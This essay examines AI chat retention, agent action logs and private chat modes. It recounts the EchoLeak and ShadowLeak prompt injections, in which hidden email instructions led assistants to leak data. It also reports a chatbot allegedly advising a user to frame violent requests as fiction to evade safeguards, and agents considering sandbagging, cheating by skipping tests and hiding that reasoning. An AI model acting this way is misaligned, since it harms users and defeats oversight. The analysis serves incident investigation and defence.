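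OpenAI also fought to keep the chat logs under seal in the California lawsuits. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown compelling reasons to seal them, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, but withheld exchanges about making weapons and explosives. Without the order, the public would have depended on leaks. Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present mass-shooting scenarios as fictional to get around its safeguards. If that is accurate, her chats contain evidence of a fault in the product as well as of her intentions.

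### Guardrails without storage

Meta tells its critics that a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request without anyone keeping a copy. In remarks published by Good Morning America, Will Cathcart told reporters that Incognito Chat will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely". Incognito Chat accepts only text, and users have to confirm their age. It is better to prevent a harmful answer than to keep a record of one for a court.

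Disappearing chats may prevent some of the harm that these families describe. Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT built on earlier conversations with their son (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*). An assistant that starts afresh each time cannot do that, and it would also be worse at acting as the same devoted companion for ten months. This is a better argument for Meta's design than the promise of good guardrails, although the design does not protect against harm within a single long conversation.

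Guardrails sometimes fail, and without chat records nobody can find out how often. According to Fortune, ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam Raine crisis resources but frequently did not. After his parents sued, OpenAI promised to strengthen its safeguards in longer conversations. Companies should look for such weaknesses by having testers pose as vulnerable users, but testers have to guess how a distressed teenager will behave over several months, which a real chat history would show.

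The age check would not have helped in the best-known cases either. Meta's minimum age is 13, while Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16. The British boy was also old enough, and he had installed a VPN, software that hides a user's location, to reach Character.AI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that chatbots including Meta AI posed "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers (Torney, 2025). He testified before Incognito Chat existed, so his testimony is a reason to ask Meta for evidence about the new mode but does not show that the mode itself is unsafe.

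### Copies that users keep themselves

The other reply is that people who want a record can make one by copying an important answer into a note or taking a screenshot, so no company would need to hold everyone else's chats. This works for an adult who asks about a contract and later wants to prove that the advice was wrong. But it requires the user to recognise during the conversation that something is going wrong, and to want someone else to know.

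Children often want the opposite. The British boy's mother checked his computer several times and saw nothing worrying, and the family found the messages only after he had become hostile and threatened to run away. An adult with a delusion may not see any harm to record. Jain also represents Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old from Wisconsin. Jain says Irwin came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered how to bend time. Someone in that state might save the chat as proof, but might also lose it in a crisis.

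Sometimes the person with the strongest claim to a chat record never used the chatbot, and a dead user cannot explain where the copies are. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*, the family had recovered only some of the chats and believed that the most recent ones might show how the chatbot pushed him towards violence. In a complaint summarised in Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, the estate says OpenAI withheld the full history, citing a separate confidentiality agreement. Adams could not have kept a copy of conversations she took no part in, and her son had no reason to keep one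 for her.

Keeping chats by default does not guarantee that such a record will exist, because users can still delete them. But Setzer, Raine and Nelson left enough of their histories for their families to use. People's tendency to stick with defaults is therefore also a reason to keep chats, because it preserves evidence for those who never expect to need it.

Keeping chats as evidence requires less access than searching them for misuse. For a lawsuit, a copy has to survive until a court or a bereaved family asks for it, and a company could in principle keep that copy sealed from its own staff and advertisers. To find misuse, software and sometimes people have to read conversations while the user is still active. A company that kept chats only as evidence could promise much more privacy than one that also searched them for threats, but it would have had no warning about Van Rootselaar.

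## The case for keeping a log of every agent action

The lawsuits over chatbots are about what people did after reading a reply. An agent can send an email, issue a refund or delete a file without anyone reading its output first, which is why many people who accept disappearing chats reject disappearing agent logs.

An agent's mistake can harm someone who has never used the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If a real shop's agent overcharged a customer this way, the customer would have had no say in how long the shop kept its logs and might not know that an AI had handled the payment.

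Some actions are also hard to undo. Nobody can unsend an email, and a bank will want evidence before it reverses a payment. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent is counted only as having failed the task, whether it makes a minor syntax error or deletes an entire branch of a project. But to restore the branch, its owner needs to know what the agent deleted and when.

Agents also do much of their work while nobody is watching. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to a desktop computer on the same network, then walked away and forgot about it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the agent made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris could see the damage, but he needed a record of the agent's commands to tell which ones had caused it.

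### What makes an agent go wrong

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from an individual's error to the conditions and company practices that made it likely. They group causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model and its tools. A fault in any of these can affect every user at once. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt.

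Contextual factors are the task, tools and information an agent has on a particular occasion. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order system is limiting requests, the agent can't see the orders, so it gives worse, generic advice even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts during a task. A coding assistant adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to understand that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It might decide to build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one, or carry out a good plan but leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

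A single incident can involve all three types of cause. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow. If the agent then sends private data to a stranger, the causes may include a weak input filter, the malicious page and the agent's failure to treat the page as information rather than instructions. Separating these causes is useful because different people can fix them. For example, the developer can improve the filter, and the business using the agent can block the page.

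### The records that identify each cause

Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes it can help identify.

| Record | Causes it helps identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, history of changes | System factors |
| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual factors |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and stored data | Contextual factors |
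| The model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | All three |

If the agent in the earlier example booked the wrong Tuesday, a list of its actions would confirm the date it entered. The user's prompt would show whether the user asked for that date, and a copy of the dentist's page would show whether the website displayed the wrong one. If both were correct, the investigator would check the agent's reasoning.

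Even a full log of the model's inputs and outputs can omit information an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. An investigator who wants to rerun the task will also need the same version of the model and the same settings.

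### How long to keep complete logs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, store complete logs by default for an initial period and keep them longer if an incident needs further investigation. They cite Anthropic's terms for business customers as a similar practice. In May 2025 those terms set retention at 30 days in ordinary cases and up to two years for detected violations of Anthropic's rules. Whether 30 days is long enough for agent logs depends on how quickly people notice agents' mistakes.

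Some logs should last longer even if nobody has reported a problem, because an incident is more likely or would do more harm. Ezell and colleagues give the examples of agents that help with financial decisions, agents that can make purchases through a user's accounts and agents that view weapons-related material.

Complete logs need not circulate widely. Incident reports could contain redacted versions, and the developer could keep the full log for investigators who ask for it.

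This advice is hardest to apply under zero data retention, a contract in which the provider agrees not to store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. That seems right for misuse, since a provider can turn away customers it does not trust. But a reputable hospital or law firm can still receive a malicious email, and its agent can still misread a date. Eligibility rules do little to prevent such attacks and accidents, so a customer with this kind of contract has good reason to keep its own log.

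### The EchoLeak case

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could use it to extract an organisation's private data by emailing one of the organisation's employees, who did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files, follow instructions hidden in the email and send private information to the attacker.

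Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw and told her it had not affected any customers. By Ezell and colleagues' definitions, the flaw was therefore a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. They use it to show how little outsiders can establish about even a well-publicised failure.

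Public information reveals some causes of each type. Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch the malicious email or stop private data from leaving, but Microsoft has not published the full design of those defences. The context included that email, which was in an inbox Copilot could read, but outsiders know little about which other emails would have worked. Copilot's cognitive error may have been mistaking the hidden instructions for a request from its user, or recognising them as malicious and obeying anyway.

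To decide between those explanations, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning trace. The email would show which instructions reached the model. Aim's researchers knew what it contained because they wrote it, but the victim of a real attack would first have to find it. The intermediate prompts, in which Copilot's software combined the employee's question with the documents it had retrieved, would show whether anything marked the email as coming from a stranger. The reasoning trace, the text in which some models work through a problem before answering, might show whether the model noticed that the instructions were suspicious.

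The right fix depends on the answer. If nothing in the prompt separated the email from the employee's question, Microsoft could start by labelling text from outside the organisation, a defence that Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend in *EchoLeak*. If the model recognised the threat and complied anyway, labels alone would not be enough. Reddy and Gujral could not determine which happened because they worked only from public data. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences because Microsoft's filters are proprietary.

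However, there may have been no reasoning trace to keep. Aim's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), identifies the underlying model as GPT-4, which ordinarily answers without writing out its reasoning first. For an agent built on such a model, investigators would have to rely on the other records.

Saving the employee's chats would not have been enough either. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, so the chat would have shown an answer with no sign of where the instructions came from. Copilot's audit log is more useful because, according to Microsoft, it records who used Copilot and when, with references to the files and other resources that Copilot drew on. If complete, the log could have led an investigator to the email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a separate flaw that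 reportedly let people use Copilot to read files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

A similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, known as ShadowLeak, shows why the provider may have to keep the log. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a malicious email could make the tool send private data from a user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. The tool would send the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might record nothing, and OpenAI might hold the only record of what the attacker took. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in August, with no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

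### Who should keep the record

AI developers, government safety institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026, and the recommendations that followed included auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Auditability here means authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it is running and afterwards.

The Singapore recommendations divide responsibility for logging between an agent's developer and its deployer. The developer should build a system that logs inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The developer should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer, such as a hotel that uses the agent to handle bookings, should adapt the logging to its own business, protect the log against tampering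 and set up alerts.

When several agents work together, the operator of the software that passes work between them (the orchestration layer) has to keep their logs consistent. This duty will often be the hardest to assign. If a traveller's assistant deals directly with the hotel's agent, each company holds half of the record, and there may be no orchestrator responsible for combining them.

The part of the log shown to users serves a different purpose from the part investigators need. OpenAI has proposed an "action ledger" that would let users check an agent's work without slowing it down by approving every step. Google's approach is to log the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs in more detail for the company running it. Google also warns that these logs need protection, since they may contain sensitive information that an attacker would want.

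### Single calls, whole runs and context

It isn't obvious what counts as a complete log. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and distinguishes several levels of logging.

An invocation-level log records each call to a model or tool. For the dental booking, it would include the time the agent submitted the form and the date it entered. An execution-level log links those calls as parts of one run, so an investigator can follow the date from the dentist's calendar to the form. Execution context adds which agent was acting, its relationship to any others and its state. If one agent found the slot and another made the booking, the context would help show which had the wrong date. A communication-level log would also contain the message in which the first agent passed the date to the second.

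The links between tool calls matter because each call can look harmless by itself. OpenAI has argued that an incident may result from the order and combination of calls rather than from one failure. For example, a sales agent has good reasons to open a customer list and to send emails. An investigator needs the record of the whole run to see that the agent opened the list because a stranger's message told it to, then emailed the list to the stranger.

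Wang and colleagues found that existing methods commonly record inputs, outputs and operational details such as timing, but less often record reasoning or permissions. A log without permissions might show that an agent deleted a folder but not whether anyone had authorised the deletion. Existing methods also record messages between agents less consistently than what each agent does locally.

The survey gives some support both to logging everything and to logging less. A company could store an enormous amount of private data and still lack the evidence to explain an incident. But if the software did not record something at the time, nobody can faithfully recover it later. Wang and colleagues suggest withholding one type of record at a time to find out which types an analysis needs, then looking for the smallest sufficient set. Until companies have done this for their own agents, keeping complete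 logs is a sensible precaution, though some of the records will probably prove unnecessary.

### Whether to trust an agent's written reasoning

A reasoning trace can reveal what an agent's actions do not. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming before it answered honestly. The answer alone would have given no reason for concern. Ezell and colleagues cite another OpenAI evaluation, in which an agent's trace contained its strategy for cheating by skipping the tests of its code.

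But Ezell and colleagues concede that written reasoning does not always reflect what led a model to its answer. Training can make this worse. They cite research which found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. An investigator who finds a plausible explanation in a trace should therefore check it against the rest of the log.

A better test is to change the suspected cause and run the task again. Wang and colleagues' DoVer method alters a suspect message, instruction or plan, then reruns the later steps to see whether the outcome changes. If Copilot stopped leaking data once investigators removed the email, they would know the email had mattered, whatever the model had written about it. Rerunning a task requires a good record of the original inputs, so doubts about written reasoning strengthen the case for keeping the other parts of the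 log. A rerun won't always be possible, because the website may have changed since the incident or the action may be unsafe to repeat.

### Logs that nobody reads

A log can prevent problems only if a person or a program reads it and acts on what it contains. Kirgis and colleagues show how much people miss when they don't read logs. They analysed the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a simulated airline's customer-service department. They found errors or ambiguities in half of the 50 tasks, and excluding those tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

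The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed it to. An airline choosing between them on scores alone could have paid for a lot of improper refunds and upgrades.

Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is not yet standard practice because it takes time and money, and evaluators face little accountability for skipping it. They studied tests, where researchers have chosen the tasks and usually know the right answers. A company with millions of users has far more logs and no right answers to check them against, so analyzing them is likely to take more time and money.

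AI models can do much of the work of reading logs, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a particular behaviour in a log is far easier than carrying out a long task. The software still has to recognise the problem. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot has a field that shows whether Copilot detected a prompt injection in something it read. In the EchoLeak case, Aim's email got past the filter meant to catch it, so that field would presumably have shown no injection.

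Logs are more dependable for investigating harm than for preventing it. A log that nobody read at the time can still help a customer recover money months later and help a developer fix the fault before it affects someone else.

### A record of everything the user did

The most serious objection is that a complete log of an agent's work is also a detailed record of its user's life. The log of a dental booking could include the user's address, insurance details and free afternoons. An agent that manages someone's email and bank account would leave a much fuller record than most people's chats do.

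At work, an employer may be able to read the records of an employee's AI use. Microsoft says an organisation's compliance tools can display the prompts its staff give Copilot and the responses they receive, and that the audit log includes references to the files involved. An investigator would need this information after a leak. A manager could also use it to find out which employee had asked for help with a complaint about the manager.

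To protect privacy, Ezell and colleagues propose storing logs under anonymised user and session identifiers. That helps only a little when the agent has typed the user's name into a form, because the log then contains the name. Redaction and encryption could limit who sees such details. Ezell and colleagues also advise keeping logs longer for riskier work. Managing someone's money is both risky and private, so a company that followed this advice would keep some of its most sensitive logs for the longest time.

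The argument about third parties also supports both sides. The people an agent affects never agreed to appear in its log or to have it deleted. An agent that summarises someone's messages has to read what their friends wrote, and a complete log would keep a copy even if those friends had set the messages to disappear after a day.

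## Whether a disappearing chat is really deleted

An AI company's records can preserve a disappearing chat, just as an agent's log can preserve a message that its sender set to disappear. When a user closes a private chat in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, it vanishes from the screen at once, but the company may keep a copy for another month or two, and parts of it for years. Meta says its Incognito Chat leaves no copy on its servers. Outsiders can check part of that claim, but they can't check the other four companies' claims about deletion.

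### What the companies promise

The table compares the private modes of the five assistants, using the terms their makers had published by early December 2026. Claude's terms come from Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and its general retention policy. The fullest account for Grok is an older FAQ from xAI (2025), which built Grok and now operates as SpaceXAI. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from xAI's terms of service with the same 30-day limit.

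| Private mode | On by default? | Provider copy | Exceptions | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | No | Up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons | Current in December 2026 |
| Claude: incognito chat | No | 30 days, or longer if an employer's policy says so | Flagged chats up to 2 years and their safety scores up to 7; feedback 5 years; legal duties and disputes | Current in December 2026 |
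| Gemini: temporary chat, or history switched off | No | About 2 months (previously 72 hours) | Human-reviewed chats and feedback up to 3 years; security, abuse and legal reasons | October and November 2026 |
| Grok: Private Chat | No | Up to 30 days | Copies no longer linked to the account; safety, security or legal reasons | May 2025 |
| Meta AI: Incognito Chat | No | None, according to Meta | None stated | October 2026 |

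Users have to turn on each of the five private modes. Someone who forgets can delete an ordinary chat afterwards, and in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok the company then has up to 30 days to erase its copy, the same as for a private chat. If the user would have deleted the chat that evening, the private mode barely reduces how long the company keeps it. The mode mainly stops the company from training on the chat and, in ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the chat out of the assistant's memory.

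Google says Gemini also deletes ordinary chats, which is unusual. It does so after 18 months unless the user picks three months, 36 months or no limit. Of the five, this comes closest to making chats disappear by default, although 18 months leaves plenty of time for a leak, a lawsuit or a change of owner.

### Gemini's move from three days to two months

Until November 2026, Gemini had by far the shortest retention period of the four assistants that keep a copy. In its privacy pages of 26 October, Google still said it kept temporary chats, and chats written with activity saving off, for 72 hours. On 16 November Google changed the period to around two months, as Dellinger reported in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026).

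Google confirmed the change, which applies to future chats, in a blog post. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) described a global update that would arrive over the following weeks. When Dellinger wrote, the setting inside Gemini still gave the old figure, so a user could find two different promises from Google on the same day.

The blog post presents longer storage as a way to make Gemini safer as AI systems get smarter. Google declined to tell Dellinger why it needed roughly 20 times as long. *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Google also did not answer when asked whether the change would affect how people access or review the chats. One plausible reason for the longer storage is that a reviewer with two months of text, rather than three days, could connect worrying chats written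 several weeks apart.

The same update splits Gemini's Keep Activity setting into separate settings for history and training, so people can keep their old chats without contributing them to training. Christakis had asked for this, but only if users did not have to accept longer retention in exchange.

Сизов reports that Google will leave both new settings off for people who had already switched Keep Activity off, which respects their earlier choice. But they will be worse off, because Google will keep their future chats on its servers for two months, and many of them presumably switched Keep Activity off when the page listed a retention period of three days.

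### Copies that outlast the deadline

The standard deletion periods apply only to chats that nobody flags, reviews, rates or needs for a court case. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety score for up to seven, so it could still hold the score five years after deleting the text. Its retention policy does not exempt incognito chats.

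Sending feedback can have a similar effect. Under Google's October terms, when a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours to understand the comment. Someone might ask about chest pains in the morning and praise a recipe in the evening. Both chats could go to a specially trained review team, and Google could keep them, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback for five years.

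Removing the user's identity from a chat offers some privacy but weakens the user's control over it. OpenAI's 30-day deadline for erasing deleted chats does not apply to those it has already separated from the user's account, and xAI has a similar exception. Once a company no longer knows whose chat it is holding, it cannot act on that person's request to delete it. The text may still contain identifying details, such as an employer, a street or an unusual illness.

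Memories also remain after a chat is deleted, so a woman who tells ChatGPT she is pregnant and later deletes the chat might still get meal plans that leave out soft cheese. OpenAI says that even with memory and personalisation off, ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations. Claude's incognito chats neither use the assistant's memory nor add to it.

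At work, the employer may be the one most likely to read an employee's private chat. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's account owners can export incognito chats, and Anthropic keeps these chats for longer than 30 days if the organisation's policy requires it. OpenAI makes temporary chats available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days, even if they have set a different retention period for everything else. An employee who sees a ghost icon and a black border around the screen might reasonably expect more privacy.

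Some copies leave the provider. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT that send data to outside services, and those services follow their own privacy policies. If one of them helps a user compare insurance quotes in a temporary chat, it may keep the details longer than OpenAI keeps the chat. OpenAI's own backups may also hold an Enterprise customer's saved file for up to 30 days after it expires or someone deletes it.

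### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

A legal hold can suspend deletion for every user. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Users' chats might show how often it did so. The Times and other publishers worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

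On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Someone who opened a temporary chat on 1 May could have expected OpenAI to erase it by the end of the month, but the order required OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

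The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers, or to businesses with zero data retention. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after 26 September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already preserved. On its page about the case, OpenAI repeats its usual promise to delete within 30 days "unless we are required to retain it for legal or security reasons", an exception that covered almost every ChatGPT consumer for more than four months.

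The publishers also wanted to read many chats, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing details that identified the users. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, and proposed searching the sample and handing over only the relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

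The two orders put different people at risk. The first preserved chats that users had tried to delete. The second exposed conversations to opposing lawyers, but the sample could not include chats that OpenAI had already fully deleted. Deleting chats early therefore protects users from lawsuits that have not started yet. It also limits how many private chats a new order can preserve on its first day. Under OpenAI's 30-day window, that is a month of chats, and under Gemini's old window it would have been three days.

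### How Incognito Chat works

Meta tries to avoid the problem by never storing the conversation. Its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the system behind Incognito Chat, which handles a question roughly as follows.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose. It connects through a relay run by another company, so that Meta does not see the phone's internet address.
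2. Meta's systems choose a machine with a trusted execution environment, the sealed area in which the AI will run. They do this without knowing who the user is, which makes it hard for anyone to steer one person's questions to a machine they have tampered with.
3. The machine proves to the phone which software it is running. Its processor, made by AMD, computes a digest of the software as it starts up. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor signs the result with a key unique to that chip.
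4. The phone checks the signature, checks that the proof is fresh, and checks that the software's fingerprints appear in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. If a check fails, the phone refuses the connection.
5. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the sealed machine hold. The machine decrypts the question, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.
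6. The software that handled the request has no access to a database and writes the question to no storage. The model also discards its working notes on the text, known as a cache, when the request ends.

Because the machine retains nothing, the phone has to resend the whole conversation with every new question. If the user asks what a rash might be and then whether it is contagious, the second request contains both questions and the first answer. The phone holds the conversation, and TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) explains that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context.

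A ChatGPT or Claude user has to trust the company to find and erase its copy of every such chat on time. An Incognito Chat user instead has to trust that the sealed machine runs the software Meta described, and that this software has no way of saving the chat.

### What still leaves the sealed area

Web searches are the most obvious exception. When Meta AI needs current information, it sends a query out of the sealed machine in a form the search engine can read. Meta does not link the search to the user's identity, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), and users can turn searching off. This protects privacy well for a question about flu symptoms, but less well if the query itself names a small employer and the medical condition of one of its staff.

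Meta also needs some information to keep the machines running. The white paper describes counts of requests and errors, plus log messages that can leave a machine only if they match approved patterns. Engineers cannot log in to a machine and browse its contents, and have to use a restricted diagnostic tool. The approved patterns deserve close inspection because one loosely written pattern could let part of someone's conversation out in an error message.

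The size of encrypted traffic can leave a trace of a chat. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a security audit by Trail of Bits, found that the system did not mask the size of the model's output. An observer who could measure this might guess how long an answer was, and an unusually short one might suggest a refusal. This reveals far less than a transcript would.

The phone can keep copies of a chat besides screenshots. In its white paper, Meta defines a "transparency report" as an on-device record of the data, metadata and proofs from an interaction. Such a report helps a researcher see exactly what the phone sent, but someone hiding a conversation from a partner would want to know whether the phone was keeping one.

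### What outsiders can verify

Researchers whom Meta considers eligible can obtain the programs that run on the sealed machines and compare them with the fingerprints in Cloudflare's log. The models and their system prompts stay private, although Meta logs their fingerprints too. An outsider could therefore tell that Meta had changed a prompt but could not read the new one. A hidden prompt cannot cause a chat to be saved if the surrounding software has nowhere to write it. It could matter more for searches, if it influences what the model puts in a query.

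Secorizon, a security firm, examined 40 of the log's sections in May 2026, the month Incognito Chat launched. Thirty were still at their first entry and Meta had not started the other ten, TechRepublic reported. Meta now says in its white paper that it releases a new version of the basic system image every week. If it was doing so in May, at least one section should have moved past its first entry. This suggests that the public evidence for Meta's claim was missing when users first had to rely on it, though TechRepublic rightly adds that the finding does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

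Trail of Bits listed 28 findings, several of them high severity. One was that outside reviewers could not build the system image themselves and get the same fingerprint, so they could not confirm that the program Meta logged matched the source code they had read. The fingerprint alone shows only that a machine is running the logged program. Another serious finding was that the system did not check whether the Nvidia chips running the model were genuine and correctly set up.

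Meta appears to have fixed some of this. By October 2026, its white paper described a check on the Nvidia chips, with the machine shutting down if the check fails. It also described expiry dates for old software, another feature the auditors had found missing. The paper is vaguer about rebuilding the programs. It says researchers can "reproduce their role in close-to-production environments", which could mean a full rebuild from source or only running a copy that Meta supplies.

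Even if all the software works correctly, users still have to trust Cloudflare and Meta. Cloudflare's log is a simple list, without the mathematical structure that would help outsiders detect a rewritten entry. The memory on the Nvidia chips is not encrypted, so someone with physical access could in principle attack it, and Meta controls the machines. Meta considers such attacks difficult because of how the chips are packaged and how fast their memory runs.

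NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers another independent assessment, of WhatsApp's message summaries, which use the same system. Both audits came before Incognito Chat launched, so neither shows how the finished product behaves. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, praises the design for setting a new bar for confidential AI but calls its verifiable transparency "still partial". That seems about right, because Meta has given outsiders much more to check than its rivals have, but outsiders have not yet been able to check all of it.

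### The comparison with Snapchat

Snapchat promised that snaps would disappear forever, but a recipient could find the videos simply by plugging a phone into a computer. In its 2014 case, the FTC also alleged that Snapchat kept telling senders they controlled how long a snap lasted, even after a security researcher had warned the company about apps that saved snaps. Snapchat had promised to tell senders about screenshots too, but recipients with older iPhone software could easily avoid the alert.

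All of that evidence was on recipients' phones, where researchers and journalists could find it without anyone's permission. The provider's copy of an AI chat is in a data centre, so if OpenAI or Google failed to delete temporary chats on time, outsiders could not discover this by examining a phone. A leak, a whistleblower or a court order might reveal it years later.

Snapchat made an absolute promise, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now disclose in their help pages that they keep a copy. A button marked "temporary" or "incognito" may still mislead a user who never reads those pages, but the company can point to the disclosure. Meta's statement that nobody can read an incognito chat is riskier because it is absolute.

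Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, had been uploading far more of its customers' data than it needed. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). In July 2026, Elon Musk responded that the company would delete all the user data uploaded until then, and that "Zero anything whatsoever will remain." Customers could not confirm this, since an empty account page would look the same whether or not the company had wiped its backups.

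### A test that would settle the question

An independent auditor could test an ordinary provider by planting chats and then looking for them. The auditor would open accounts without telling the company which ones, and put an invented phrase and an invented fact in each conversation, such as an allergy to a fruit that does not exist. The auditor would need the fact as well as the phrase because a memory or a summary might preserve the fact in different words.

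Some of the chats would be temporary, and others would be ordinary chats that the auditor then deleted. To test the exceptions, the auditor would give one chat a thumbs-up and send a message likely to trigger a safety filter in another. The auditor would leave a few ordinary chats undeleted as a control. After the promised deletion window, the auditor would search the company's databases, backups, review queues, training data and contractors' systems. If the search missed the undeleted chats, it would be too weak to prove anything about the rest. A second search a month or two later would catch slow backups.

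The company would have to give the auditor access to its systems, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it. The audit could also miss copies stored anywhere the auditor didn't think to look. Tests that users can run themselves cannot replace an audit. Asking ChatGPT whether it remembers a deleted chat tests its memory but not OpenAI's storage, and downloading an account's data would miss any copy the company had already separated from the account.

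Researchers could test Meta's design without searching a whole data centre. They would build the software from its source code and check that its fingerprints match those that users' phones accept. They would then run it on their own machine, send it planted chats, and examine every log message, error report and search query that came out. They would also need to watch the public log for several months to check that Meta did not switch to a different version after the test.

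## Whether a disappearing default changes what people say and choose

Users can't see whether a company deletes a chat, so what they are willing to type depends on what they believe will happen to it. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether people open up more to a chatbot that promises to forget them, in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They found that people felt slightly more comfortable, but only in some conversations. There is much less evidence about defaults, partly because the private modes of all five leading assistants are off by default.

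### A chatbot that promised to forget

Cox and colleagues recruited 127 American adults, who each talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. For 63 participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them, and they could see the first conversation above the new one during their second session.

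One session covered loneliness and lost relationships, and the other covered subjects such as music and cooking. Half the participants had the emotional session first. Everyone answered the same main questions, and a typical conversation took about three minutes. Participants then rated the experience on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Stranger | Companion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
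| Comfort, emotional questions | 5.98 | 5.53 | Yes (p = .036) |
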